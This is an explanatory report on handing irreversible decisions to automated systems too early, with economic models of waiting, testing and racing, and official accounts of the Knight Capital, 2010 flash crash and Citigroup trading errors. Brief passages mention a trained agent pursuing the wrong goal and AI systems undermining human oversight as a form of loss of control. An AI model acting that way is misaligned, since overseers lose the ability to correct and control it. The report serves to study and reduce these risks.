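# Handing irreversible, high-stakes decisions to automated systems too early: what goes wrong and which safeguards help

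## What it means to hand over an irreversible decision

Automated decision-making is the use of machines, usually computer programs, to make or shape decisions that people used to make. Governments use it to check benefit claims, trading firms to buy and sell shares, and armed forces to find targets. Giving a machine authority over such a decision is a *handover*. A handover is *premature* when the evidence available at the time did not justify it, whatever happened afterwards. The mistake matters most for an *irreversible decision*, one whose harm nobody can undo, or can undo only so slowly or at such expense that much of it remains.

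A woman on unemployment benefit gets a letter from the benefit office telling her to repay several thousand pounds. A program calculated the sum by comparing two sets of records, and no official looked at her file before the letter went out. Whether she can pay next month's rent depends on the program being right.

A trading firm connects a new program to a stock exchange. The program sends thousands of orders a minute, far more than anyone at the firm could read, and each completed trade commits the firm's money.

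A military commander has a list of suspected enemy positions that software compiled from surveillance data. She has a few minutes to choose which to strike, and her officers have no time to check the original images.

### Deployers, developers and machines with the wrong aims

The *deployer* is the organisation or official that puts a system to use and decides how much authority it gets. The developer is whoever built it. A benefit office may buy its program from a contractor, while a trading firm often writes its own and so fills both roles. Even then, writing the code and connecting it to a live exchange are separate decisions.

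Knowing which tool an organisation uses therefore tells you little about how much authority the tool has. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their procedures, doctrine and training. They also describe the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. The developer was responsible for the faults in the software. But the organisation relying on the system had to judge it more likely that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft than that the accounts were wrong.

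A deployer's misjudgment is also different from *misalignment*, the AI safety term for a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, gives an example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A handover can be premature without any misalignment. The program that wrote to the benefit claimant may have compared the two sets of records exactly as specified, and the comparison may be a poor way of finding out what she owes.

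The two problems can occur together. If a model shows unintended behaviour in testing and a company puts it in charge of payments anyway, the behaviour is misalignment and the decision to rely on the model is a misjudgment. AI safety writers have mostly focused on misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight. A footnote distinguishes this from "passive" loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control.

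Premature handovers are closer to the passive kind, although the footnote concerns broad adoption across society and a premature handover can be one decision by one office. Deployers also have a part in the active scenarios, for which the same chapter lists three conditions: a capable system, a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Deployers largely choose the setting, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

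### Grades of authority

An automated system can be given different levels of authority. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading them to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, includes a version of that scale. At the lowest level the system offers no help, and at the next three it gives advice. At the fifth it acts if a person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top four it acts by itself, and these levels differ only in what it reports afterwards. A scale with four levels is enough for most purposes.

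| Grade of authority | What the machine does | If the person does nothing | In a benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests one or more courses of action | Nothing happens | The program lists claims that look overpaid |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Nothing happens | The program drafts a debt notice, which a clerk must confirm |
| Acts unless a person vetoes | Announces an action and allows a limited time to stop it | The action goes ahead | The program sends the notice after two days unless a clerk stops it |
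| Acts alone | Acts, and may or may not report it | The action has already happened | The program sends the notice |

The change from requiring a person's approval to giving them only a veto needs the closest attention, though it looks small on paper. When a clerk falls behind with her queue, the notices she hasn't reviewed are held under an approval rule but go out under a veto rule.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that the autonomy of an AI agent (a program that can take actions as well as produce text) is a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step, and a weaker one can run unattended on a narrow, simple task. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent is able to do. A program with access only to a calculator may run all day without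 supervision and do little damage. A deployer therefore has to decide both what the agent can access and how often it must consult its user.

These grades describe the formal arrangement, which can be quite different from the real one. Suppose a program flags 400 claims a day as overpaid, and officially these flags are only "advice". One clerk handles them, and a proper check takes 20 minutes per file, so she can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If she has to clear the whole list, the other 376 go through without a proper check, and the program has in effect decided 94 per cent of the cases. This can happen even if the clerk is neither lazy nor credulous, because whoever set the staffing and the daily target gave the program that authority, perhaps without noticing.

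*Automation bias*, the tendency of a person working with a machine to accept its output without enough checking, is a separate problem and can affect even people who have all the time they need. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows an incorrect instruction.

Both problems weaken *human approval*, the rule that a person must confirm the machine's proposal before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and think approval best suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task poses similar risks to one that needs none.

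The FAA standard is stricter, recommending that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that someone can reject the suggestion. The commander with a list of targets and a few minutes to decide is formally receiving advice, but may not have enough time to assess it and refuse.

### Degrees of irreversibility

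Very few harms are fully reversible or fully permanent, so it helps to ask what repairing a harm would require, how long it would take, and what damage would remain.

Death is the extreme case of an irreversible outcome. Compensation, apology and punishment may follow a mistaken strike, but none of them restores anything to the person killed.

A firm that buys shares by mistake can usually sell them again, but only at the price the market now offers. If its own buying pushed the price up, selling will push it back down, and the firm loses the difference. The damage is nearly all financial, but it can build up within minutes and may be large enough to bankrupt the firm.

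A wrongly claimed debt seems the most reversible of the three, because the state can cancel the claim and return what it collected. How much this repairs depends on how quickly the state does it. If an official corrects the notice within a week, the harm to the claimant is mostly a week of distress. If the correction takes three years, she may have borrowed at high interest, lost her home or fallen ill, and a refund would not undo that. A deployer can therefore make the same error more or less reversible by how it organises appeals and corrections.

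Whether decisions can be reversed also depends on how many there are. An office that can correct ten wrong notices in a week may need years to correct a hundred thousand, and a program can send a hundred thousand as easily as ten. Handing a reversible decision from a clerk to a program can therefore make it irreversible. This is also why waiting for better evidence can have value even when the program already seems to perform well.

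### Overconfidence and its rivals

When a handover goes badly, people usually conclude that those in charge trusted the machine too much. *Overconfidence* here means believing a system, or one's own judgment of it, to be better or more certain than the evidence warrants. The word covers at least three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* after reviewing the psychological literature.

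*Overestimation* is thinking a performance is better than it is. Their example is a student who believes he got five answers right on a ten-question quiz but got three. A benefit office overestimates its program if it believes that one notice in a hundred is wrong when one in ten is.

*Overplacement* is wrongly believing that one has done better than others, as when a student thinks she has the best score in the class but half the class beat her. A deployer makes the corresponding mistake by believing that a machine outperforms the people it replaces when it does not. An office could know the program's error rate exactly and still make this mistake if it never measured how often its clerks were wrong.

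*Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent certain contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. A trading firm might be right about its program's average daily profit but far too sure that no single day could ruin it. This is arguably the most dangerous of the three errors for irreversible decisions, because the harm comes from the rare bad day and an accurate average gives no protection against it. Overprecision is also persistent. Moore and Healy report that asking the question differently changes how overprecise people are but does not make them too unsure.

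Overestimation and overplacement, by contrast, tend to pull in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. The explanation that Moore and Healy offer needs no vanity. People have imperfect information about how they did, so a sensible estimate falls somewhere between what they expected and what they observed:

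estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × observed signal

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the signal gets noisier. When a task is harder than expected, the prior expectation makes people overestimate their own scores. They know even less about others' scores, so they overestimate those more and conclude that they did worse than everyone else.

Their theory concerns people judging their own performance, but the arithmetic for overestimation should also apply to people judging a machine. Suppose an office expects a program to get 95 claims in 100 right, the true figure is 75, and a short pilot measures 75. If the pilot is noisy enough to deserve only half the weight, the office will settle on 85, which is ten points too high even though the office reasoned properly. By the same reasoning, an office that expected too little would hand over decisions too late.

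Evidence of one of these errors is not evidence of another. In *Overconfidence*, Collins complains that stories of someone's downfall routinely blame overconfidence that nobody assessed beforehand. To take his example, the fact that most drivers think they are better than average does not show that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger.

There is a more basic difficulty, which is that the deployer may not have believed in the machine at all. At least four other explanations can produce the same handover:

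- Indifference: the deployer never asked how often the machine was wrong, because nothing that it cared about depended on the answer.
- Cost-cutting: it knew or suspected that the machine was worse than its staff, and accepted this because the machine was cheaper.
- Political pressure: a minister, a general or a board had promised results by a certain date, and officials who had doubts went ahead.
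- Deliberate shifting of risk: the deployer expected errors and arranged matters so that claimants, customers or civilians would bear them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deployment decisions as shaped by economic incentives, strategic pressures and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage. It warns that deployers may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards. It also notes that many AI-related harms fall on outsiders and that legal liability for them remains unclear, conditions under which deployers can benefit from shifting risk to others.

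Who bears the loss is a clue to why an organization handed over a decision. A trading firm that destroys its own capital probably cared about the outcome, so a natural first guess is that it was mistaken about the system, although a manager paid on this year's profits may have different interests from the shareholders. A benefit office that sends out incorrect debt notices loses little, at least at first, and its conduct fits several explanations equally well. The explanations can also overlap, because people who need to save money find it easier to believe that a system will save it.

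The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Better testing helps a deployer that is honestly mistaken about the error rate, but does little if the deployer already knows the rate and has decided that it is acceptable for other people to bear the errors.

### Four questions for any case

Telling these explanations apart in a real case takes evidence on four points.

1. Did the machine do what its developers built it to do? If it did, the explanation has to lie in the decision to use it for that purpose. If it malfunctioned, the deployer may still be at fault for giving an untested machine so much authority.
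2. What did the deployer believe? Memos, minutes and test reports from before the handover count for far more than what officials say at an inquiry, when both confidence and doubt have become convenient to remember.
3. What evidence was available beforehand? This decides whether the handover was premature. A disaster does not prove that it was, and a lucky run does not prove that it wasn't. Evidence that the deployer could easily have gathered, and chose not to, belongs in the answer as well.
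4. What could nobody undo? Money repaid years later should not count as harm reversed, and the answer should include whatever people lost while they waited for a correction.

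## Formal models of when a handover is too early

Calling a handover premature requires some idea of how much evidence would have been enough. Economists first studied this question for a different decision, whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict an activity. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

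Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with one tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now or wait. Developed land stays developed. At the start of the second period the owner learns what each use is worth, and an owner who waited can still pick the better one. The advantage of waiting is

value of waiting = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

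where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the average result for someone who finds out and then chooses. The second is the result for someone who has to choose on the averages alone. The first is never smaller than the second, and this holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk at all.

### A worked example

Suppose an office is considering a program that it can never withdraw. With probability 0.7 the program is good and brings a gain of 100. Otherwise it is bad and causes a permanent loss of 200. The office could first run a trial that reveals which it is, but the delay would reduce a good program's gain by a tenth.

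- Deploy now: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10
- Trial first: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63

Deploying now is better than never deploying, so an office that compares only those two options will deploy. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, most cost-benefit studies make this comparison and leave out the option of waiting. Here, leaving it out lowers the value of the decision by 53, because finding out first adds 60 and the delay subtracts 7 on average.

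If the office could withdraw a bad program after losing only 20, deploying at once would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than the trial.

The general rule is simple. Waiting costs 10 if the program is good and saves 200 if it is bad, so immediate deployment pays only when the odds of a good program are better than 200 to 10:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > permanent loss / gain lost by waiting

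Odds of 20 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.95. For the program that the office can withdraw, odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.67, are enough.

A deployer who believes the probability is 0.97 values immediate deployment at 91 and the trial at 87.3, and so skips the trial. If the correct probability is 0.7, immediate deployment is worth only 10, while the trial would have been worth 63. A deployer who believed 0.9 would also be badly overconfident, but would still choose the trial (81 against 70) and lose nothing. In this model, overconfidence does harm only when it raises the deployer's estimate above the threshold for skipping the trial, which also removes the test that would have corrected the estimate.

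A deployer with correct beliefs can still deploy too early if others bear most of the loss. Suppose its belief of 0.7 is correct, but nine-tenths of the loss from a bad program falls on claimants. Its own loss is 20, so it gets the same 64 against 63 as the office with a reversible program, and deploys. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar result for an economy that may switch to a new technology with unknown dangers. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast.

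### When waiting is the worse choice

Delay can cause deaths as well as financial losses. If a machine would prevent deaths, some people it would have saved die during the trial, and those deaths are as irreversible as any the machine might cause. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that happens while governments wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when AI developers should pause to do safety research, also counts the hazard during the pause itself. In the worked example, the trial remains the better choice until delay eliminates about 86 per cent of the gain. This wide margin depends on the numbers chosen, and the losses from delay in an emergency could easily exceed it.

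The people whom the machine would replace also make irreversible errors, so gains and losses have to be measured against what those people do now. If the existing staff would cause a permanent loss of 150 anyway, a bad program adds only 50, and the threshold for immediate deployment falls from 0.95 to 0.83. How often people make such errors is an empirical question covered later.

Waiting also helps only if the deployer learns something from it, as Fisher points out. In the example, a trial that could never expose a bad program would be worth 3, less than deploying at once. But a trial with only a 12 per cent chance of exposing a bad program is better than no trial.

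Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, distinguishes waiting idly from running a pilot, which costs money but builds the organisation's skill at using the technology. In the model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that skill exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, who works at a venture-capital firm, models only the adopter's profits, so the comparison leaves out harm to outsiders.

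The harder disagreement is over where knowledge of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives with time, however many sectors have adopted the technology. If a disaster is going to happen, each quiet year makes it a little less likely that it lies ahead, so the best path is to adopt slowly and speed up as confidence grows. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption with one in which harm shows up only in real use, and wider use makes it likelier to show. The effect of learning on early adoption then changes:

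| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the system | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| By study, without using it | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

"Optimistic" here means expecting a net benefit before learning anything. The office in the worked example expects a gain of 10, so it is optimistic and should slow down in either case. A pessimist who would otherwise never adopt may benefit from trying the system on a small scale, because that is the only way to learn whether the system is worth adopting.

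Gans's assumption seems more realistic for many of the systems in this report, since laboratory tests can't show how frightened claimants respond to a debt notice. But a period without visible harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful and half of all offices adopt it. In Gans's model, a harmful system then has a 50 per cent chance of being detected in the first period. If no harm appears, the probability that the system is harmful falls only to about 18 per cent. If harm took three years to surface, a first year without visible harm would be almost no evidence of safety.

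The theory is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When a deployer chooses how much to commit, irreversibility usually still favours caution, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies an exception when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The value of waiting may also be modest in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which the value of waiting mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

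### The optimizer's curse

So far we have simply assumed the probability of 0.7. In practice, deployers estimate it from tests, often by comparing several products and buying the one that scored best. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that a product chosen this way will, on average, perform worse than its score predicted, even when every test is unbiased. They named this effect the *optimizer's curse*.

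A test score reflects both quality and luck. The option with the highest score probably had good luck, so its score probably overstates its quality. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That value is at least as high as the winner's true value. On average, then, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and with noisy tests it is usually higher.

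In Smith and Winkler's simulations of three equally good options, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

Suppose ten companies offer an office programs that all decide 90 per cent of claims correctly, and the office tests each on 100 claims. The standard deviation of each score is 3 percentage points. The highest score will average between 94 and 95 per cent, so an office that buys the top scorer will think its error rate is little more than half the true one, even if nobody cheated or was vain. Testing each program on 10,000 claims would cut the exaggeration to about half a percentage point.

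The winner is overrated most when the options are equally good, because an option that is much better than the rest will usually win on merit. In a correction to their original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that widening the gap between options reduces this overrating more slowly than they had first reported. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 given in the original article. At two standard deviations apart, the figure is 0.21. Errors that the options share also weaken the curse, since a test that overrates every program equally gives none of them an advantage, although it does mislead the office about all of them.

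Smith and Winkler propose pulling each score towards the value expected beforehand, much like the weighted average that Moore and Healy use to explain overestimation. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply that expectation, and for a new kind of system there may be little to base it on. A cruder remedy that doesn't require a prior expectation is to retest the top scorer on fresh cases and rely only on the second score.

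### Base rates

Even an accurate score can mislead a deployer who misunderstands what it measures. Suppose a program screens a million benefit claims for fraud, and 1 per cent of them (the *base rate*) are fraudulent. The program catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
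| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are right, or about 15 per cent. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of fraud caught and *f* the share of honest claims flagged. When fraud is rare, *f* matters far more than *h*. To make even half the flags right, the developer would have to cut *f* from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

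The program decides 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would decide 99 per cent correctly. A developer can also produce a misleading figure in good faith by testing on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims. In that test 95 per cent of the program's flags would be correct, but in the benefit office only 15 per cent would be.

Whether this makes the handover premature depends on what happens after a file is flagged. If every flag triggers a demand for repayment, the office will wrongly accuse 49,500 people. If clerks review the flagged files instead, and each can properly check 24 a day, the office needs roughly eleven clerks for a year. The program may still be useful in that case because it has narrowed a million files to 58,500.

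### One rule and many officials

A program can have the same average error rate as the officials it replaces and still be more dangerous. Suppose 20,000 of the million claimants have irregular incomes, and 100 officials share these claims equally. Each official has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding the rule for irregular incomes, independently of the others. About five officials will misunderstand it and together mishandle about 1,000 claims. The number varies from year to year but will almost never reach 3,000.

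If one program handles all the claims instead, and it also has a 5 per cent chance of containing the misunderstanding, the expected number of errors is still 1,000. But the program will make the error on either none of the claims or all 20,000.

If the office can correct 3,000 cases a year, it will clear the officials' mistakes in about four months but would need nearly seven years to clear the program's. Overprecision is also especially harmful when an error is all-or-nothing, because the average number of errors that the office expects will never occur.

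The officials' advantage is smaller if they learned from the same faulty manual, because they will then make the same mistake and their errors will be less independent than the example assumes. Automation also has an advantage, because a repeated error is easier to recognise and fix than scattered human mistakes, which may never come to light. Once someone finds the error, a developer can change one rule and identify everyone affected. This helps only if somebody is looking for errors and the office listens to the first few claimants who complain.

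### Racing to be first

Competition can push deployers past the threshold even when all of them understand the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

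Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. Against that, it has an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The two effects balance at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, so disaster has a probability of 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity brings the figures down to zero and 60 per cent. A larger μ makes skill count for more and cutting corners for less, which also lowers the risk.

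Surprisingly, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each of the two teams learns its own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an extra reason to take risks.

These results rest on strong assumptions: there is one prize, each team chooses its level of safety once, and caution always slows a team down. The model also describes teams building a system, not deployers deciding how much authority to give one. It partly fits trading firms chasing the same opportunity. It doesn't fit a benefit office with no competitors, unless a minister's deadline creates similar pressure to move fast.

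Changing the assumptions can reverse the conclusions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and continuously adjust their speed, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can restrain them. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Information about a rival's progress also helps in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they cannot use information to respond to a rival's move.

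Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe progress and faster, better-paid, unsafe progress. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. This pattern suggests a race, but the stakes were small and the researchers found it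 only after their main predictions had failed.

### Three routes to the same launch

In these models, a deployer can skip a worthwhile trial for very different reasons. The table below uses the earlier example of a program that is good with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a permanent loss of 200. The last two columns give each choice's value as the deployer sees it.

| Deployer | Believed chance that it is good | Loss the deployer bears | Gain lost by waiting | Deploy now | Trial first |
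|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 200 | 10% | 10 | 63 |
| Overconfident | 0.97 | 200 | 10% | 91 | 87.3 |
| Shifts the loss to others | 0.7 | 20 | 10% | 64 | 63 |
| Fears a faster rival | 0.7 | 200 | 90% | 10 | 7 |

The last three types all deploy immediately, so the launch alone doesn't show which type a deployer is. Theory can't settle how common each type is either, because it treats the probability, the loss and the downside of delay as known. An actual deployer may never have written any of them down, and an indifferent one may never have estimated them.

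The models predict how each deployer would respond to a change. Making the deployer bear the full loss would stop the one that shifts it to others, but not the overconfident one, which already expects to bear any loss but doesn't think one will happen. A trustworthy test result would stop only the overconfident one. The remaining deployer, which fears a rival, would wait if the rival had to wait too.

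## Official findings on automated trading losses

Internal records sometimes show why a deployer skipped a check before launching an automated system. Trading is a good place to look for such records, because exchanges record the time of every trade and regulators can demand a firm's code, emails and audits.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed what happened in the 2013 order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

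Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, so if anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

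On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders. The programme was due to start on 1 August, so Knight had four weeks between approval and launch. Knight also had a strong commercial reason to be ready, since the programme was partly meant to take business away from the firm, according to Gandel (2012), in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*.

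Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new feature. Reusing it was safe only if the old code had been removed from every server.

Technicians began installing the new code on Knight's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and one technician missed a server. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Installing the code gradually gave little protection because the programme that used the flag hadn't started yet.

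The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, naming SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. The warning may have been less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight if the same people regularly received many similar emails. The SEC does not report how many they received on an ordinary day.

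When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling. Over 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which brought Power Peg back into use on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so SMARS kept trading while the engineers searched for the cause.

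The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen. The screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had software that automatically shut down some of its strategies when they reached a loss limit, but Knight had not put such a control on SMARS.

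Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported that Knight had a trading loss of $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position. The firm survived because a group of investors put in $400 million within a week. In Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Notice Regarding Capital Infusion Transaction* (2012), Knight acknowledged that without the investment, the crisis would have threatened its ability to keep operating.

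### Which trades stood

Exchanges can cancel trades, so in principle they could have undone much of this. The NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In those six, it cancelled only the trades at extreme prices. Shares in Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose above $14. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for cancellation as $4.68, so a trade at $4.60, 31 per cent above the previous close, stood.

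Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it buy back fewer of the mistaken trades, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive complained, "This was an error, by any definition" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, replied that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

Schapiro had a point, because cancelling a trade takes money from the other party, who may have acted in good faith and already sold the shares on. Knight's loss was irreversible partly because the authorities chose to leave it with the firm that caused it. In the models of the previous section, making the deployer bear the full loss removes one motive for launching too early, but Knight launched even though it would have borne nearly all of the loss in any case.

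In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. The SEC found that some other investors got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The strict policy on cancelling trades dates from an earlier accident on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell nearly 600 points in five minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published joint findings that September, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

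The staff traced the fall to a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale was taking.

On 6 May, heavy trading did not mean that there were plenty of buyers. It usually does, so tying sales to volume is reasonable on a normal day. The first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

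This back-and-forth trading counted as volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program following the 9 per cent rule tries to sell about 9,000 in the next. If the same traders pass the same contracts around twice as fast, it tries to sell about 18,000, even though no new buyers want to keep them. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes. E-mini prices stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

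Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the exchange's records of every E-mini transaction on May 6, 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, which is evidence against the idea that their programs malfunctioned or switched to panic selling. Their usual way of trading had become dangerous in that day's market, and a firm that tested its program in isolation would have had little chance of discovering this.

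How much of the crash the selling program caused is still disputed, because several things were going wrong at once and transaction records leave out orders that traders placed and then withdrew. The 2010 findings did not mention a London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with using such orders to manipulate the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

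In the third case, a person made the mistake and a series of automated checks caught only part of it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial markets, fined Citigroup's London trading arm, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the mistaken order almost minute by minute.

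A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system and entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. One unit of the index cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size of the order in only one field, which was supposed to show the quantity multiplied by the index price. Because the price data was missing, the system had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

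A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One warning was meant to flag baskets worth more than $100 million. It was triggered, but it didn't show the basket's value because of the missing data, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find it, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

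"Hard" blocks, which no trader could override, stopped 58 of the largest individual orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the value of the remaining basket, about $196 billion.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
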